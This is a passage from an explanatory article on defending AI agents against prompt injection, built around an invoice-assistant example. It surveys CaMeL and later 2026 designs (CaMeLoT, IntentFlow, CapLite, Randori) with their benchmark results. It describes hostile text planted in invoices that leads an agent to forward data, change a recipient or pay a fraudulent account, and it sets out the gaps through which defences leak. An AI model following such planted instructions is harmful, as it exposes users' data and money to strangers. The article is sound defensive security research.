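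Suppose Maya also lets her assistant post the number of invoices it has processed on a public status page. The monitor's decision is a function *f*(*h*, *p*, *o*, *L*, *s*) of the holder, purpose, operation, data labels and destination. Compare two posts:

- "14 invoices processed"
- the full text of all 14 invoices

Both posts come from the same agent and have the same stated purpose, label and destination. The text is not an input to *f*, so the monitor must allow both or refuse both.

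The proof is short, and its conclusion is close to its assumptions. But it shows that better grants won't solve this problem and that designers need some control over content. A general scan of outgoing text is one option, but the one in the test blocked four of five legitimate actions. For the status page, a tool that accepts only a small whole number would leave very little room for a secret.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the mail

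A grant limits what a misled agent can do, but untrusted text can still influence any action the grant allows. Surapani and colleagues argue that constraining authority without modelling untrusted influence addresses only part of the cause. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in 2025, restricts that influence.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that the system builds on an arrangement of two models that he had proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans the task and never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. For Maya's request, the process would go roughly like this:

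1. The privileged model receives her request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program:

```python
invoices = search_mail("March invoices")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these", invoices)
send_email(to=address_maya_typed, body=summary)
```

2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, finds the invoices and gives them to the quarantined model.
3. The quarantined model reads them, including the stranger's line, and returns a summary.
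4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. The summary inherits these labels from the invoices, while the address counts as coming from Maya.
5. Before the email goes out, a policy checks the labels. For example, it may require that the recipient come from a trusted source and have permission to read the data.

The assistant does not forward the invoices, because the program was complete before either model processed the stranger's line and has no forwarding step. At worst, the line distorts the summary.

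The labels become necessary if Maya asks the assistant to find the address in her accountant's last email instead of typing it herself. The quarantined model must then extract an address from untrusted text, and a hostile message could make it return a different one. Willison's original design would have sent the summary to that address. CaMeL's interpreter records that the address came from an email, so the policy can refuse to send the summary or ask Maya first. Rajani and colleagues had already analysed this provenance tracking, and CaMeL applies it to programs that a model writes.

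The first evaluation of CaMeL used AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents tasks in simulated workplaces, bank accounts and travel sites and hides attacks in what they read. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks and completed a comparable share of tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two attacks succeeded. In one, the user had asked the agent to pay as a document instructed, a case CaMeL's designers had excluded from its aims. The other was an artefact of the scoring, which counted quoting hotel reviews word for word as a successful attack.

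### What work in 2026 changed

Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL again on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each:

| Model | Completed without policy checks | Completed with policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

The policies cut the number of completed tasks almost in half. The margins of error are wide because there were only sixteen tasks, but the pattern was the same for both models. No attack succeeded in any completed run with the checks on, compared with one of 240 attacks against GPT-5.2 and four of 382 against MiMo-v2.5 with them off.

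So few attacks succeeded because in about two thirds of the task and attack combinations, the attack needed a step that the plan would never contain. For example, if Maya only wanted to read the summary herself, the program would not send any email. The policy checks matter for the remaining third, where the plan already includes an action the attacker can exploit.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. If a secret condition makes the program change a variable, CaMeL labels the variable as secret. But if the condition makes the program skip the change, the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value reveals the secret too. CaMeL could also treat an untrusted value as trusted after it was inserted into longer text. The researchers designed a programming language for agents that avoids these errors, and proved its guarantees with the proof checker Lean.

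Another gap appears when agents call other agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that a group of agents can be vulnerable even if each one uses CaMeL. Suppose Maya's assistant asks a separate email agent to "send this summary to the accountant" and includes the summary in the same message. The email agent treats the whole message as instructions from its user, so its planning model reads anything the stranger's line has added to the summary and may plan a second email.

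Their repair sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels and carries the labels from one agent to the next. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and zero with the repair. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL or the repair, so the benchmark can't measure whether they benefit that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attackers have succeeded against every frontier model tested.

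The separation also seems to reduce task completion less for better models. On an industrial benchmark, CaMeL lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The repair lowered it by less than one further point for those two. These tests used no policies, so policy checks could lower completion further.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before any tool runs, so it can enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns the sequence of steps that would break it, and the model can try to repair the plan. The method can reject some safe plans because it treats a loop as if it might stop after any number of rounds.

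Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, assign a role to each argument in a tool call. An invoice may supply the body of Maya's email, for example, but not the recipient. On the three strongest models they tested, their system stopped every attack and completed 38.1–46.4% of tasks, 8–16 points more than CaMeL. They say CaMeL completed fewer because it judges each call as a whole. That explanation is doubtful, since Willison describes CaMeL policies that inspect individual arguments, as do Nikolaou and colleagues. Automatic labelling is still unreliable. On 20 real MCP tools, the system correctly identified an argument's role 87.1% of the time and a value's source 77.4% of the time.

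### A trusted source but the wrong recipient

Provenance shows where a value came from, but that may not establish that the user wanted it. Suppose Maya writes only "my accountant", and the assistant looks up the address in an outdated company directory that still lists her previous accountant. The directory is a trusted source, so a check on provenance alone would allow the email to be sent.

*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) tested 50 cases of this kind. A provenance check allowed all 50 wrong actions. The paper's system, IntentFlow, also compares each value with a record of what the user authorized. It blocked all 50 wrong actions and allowed 50 legitimate tasks. A simplified imitation of CaMeL also blocked the wrong actions, but it refused 16 of the legitimate tasks because it required every value to appear word for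 word in the request. IntentFlow avoids this with a directory that links phrases such as "my manager" to addresses. People had to write that directory by hand, and the benchmark supplied a correct record of what each user wanted, so the test doesn't show how well IntentFlow would interpret Maya's request.

Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, apply a stricter rule. Their agent commits to its actions before it reads anything, and may change something only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or other value that determines whom or what the action affects. Otherwise it asks. They compared this with CaMeL on 15 open models, most of them small enough to run locally:

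| | No defence | CaMeL | CapLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, of 13,935 | 2,322 | 20 | 0 |
| Tasks completed under attack | 50.2% | 27.2% | 29.0% |
| Tokens (units of text) processed per task | 28,000 | 93,700 | 17,100 |

CaMeL performed poorly with small models because they often can't write the program it needs. With one model, 68% of runs never produced a working program. CapLite avoids this problem but still completes far fewer tasks than an undefended agent. On two of the more capable small models, it did significantly worse than CaMeL, whose programs can repeat steps and branch based on earlier results.

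None of these designs guarantees that the summary is accurate. In IntentFlow's main test of 200 attacks, all 24 that succeeded changed the content the agent sent or saved, not where it went. The stranger's invoice could therefore still mislead Maya's accountant.

### When only the invoice names the recipient

Suppose Maya asks her assistant to pay each invoice into the account printed on it. She has authorized the payments, but the account numbers appear only in text that strangers wrote. Honest and fraudulent invoices have the same kind of source, so labeling text by its source can't distinguish them.

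Garby and colleagues let the planning model "endorse" untrusted values before seeing them, much as Rajani and colleagues let a programmer exempt part of a deputy. With Qwen3.7-plus, their agent Randori completed 36 of 48 runs in the banking tests with endorsement and 30 without it. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, the agent would have blocked these attacks, but it also could not have done the same task with an unaltered file.

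The designs treat Maya's two cases as follows:

| Design | The stranger's request to forward the invoices | Maya's request to pay the printed account |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for the tool only | Allows it | Allows it |
| ScopeGate | Refuses unless the address is on the operator's list | Allows only accounts on the operator's list |
| DelegateGuard | Refuses | Refuses until someone adds the account to the grant |
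| CaMeL with policies | Has no such step in its plan | Refuses or asks Maya |
| CapLite | Has no such step in its plan | Asks Maya |
| Randori | Has no such step in its plan | Pays if the plan endorsed the account number |

Asking Maya helps only if she has another way to verify the number. If she compares it with the same invoice, she will approve the fraud. A list of supplier accounts that someone has confirmed independently would be a better check, and businesses can use one without any AI. Such a list also suits ScopeGate, whose fixed list is a drawback when recipients change but works well for suppliers Maya pays every month. Someone would still have to confirm the account of any new supplier.

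### Policies and open-ended requests

Someone has to write these rules and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is uneasy about leaving this to users and admits he still hasn't fully figured out AWS's permission system. An assistant's vendor could supply sensible defaults for common tools, such as asking the user before taking an email's recipient from untrusted text. But the vendor doesn't know who Maya's accountant is or which customers may see which invoices.

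Frequent requests for confirmation would bring back the problem of users approving prompts without reading them. The CapLite results are mildly encouraging, because these requests accounted for only 8–12% of its failures on tasks without attacks. In 43% of the failures, the plan had the wrong actions or lacked one that the task needed. Stronger models should make fewer of these planning mistakes, as they did in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues.

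They can't remove the loss entirely, because some tasks can't be planned in advance. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that most defences can't support tasks in which the agent's next step depends on what it reads. If Maya asks her assistant to "deal with the invoices", she hasn't decided which ones to pay, question or forward. The assistant can't decide this before reading them, and if it plans afterwards, the plan may include whatever the stranger requested. It could instead read the invoices with no power to act, then give Maya a list of proposed actions showing the recipients and amounts. Her choices would become the new request, which any of the stricter designs could enforce.
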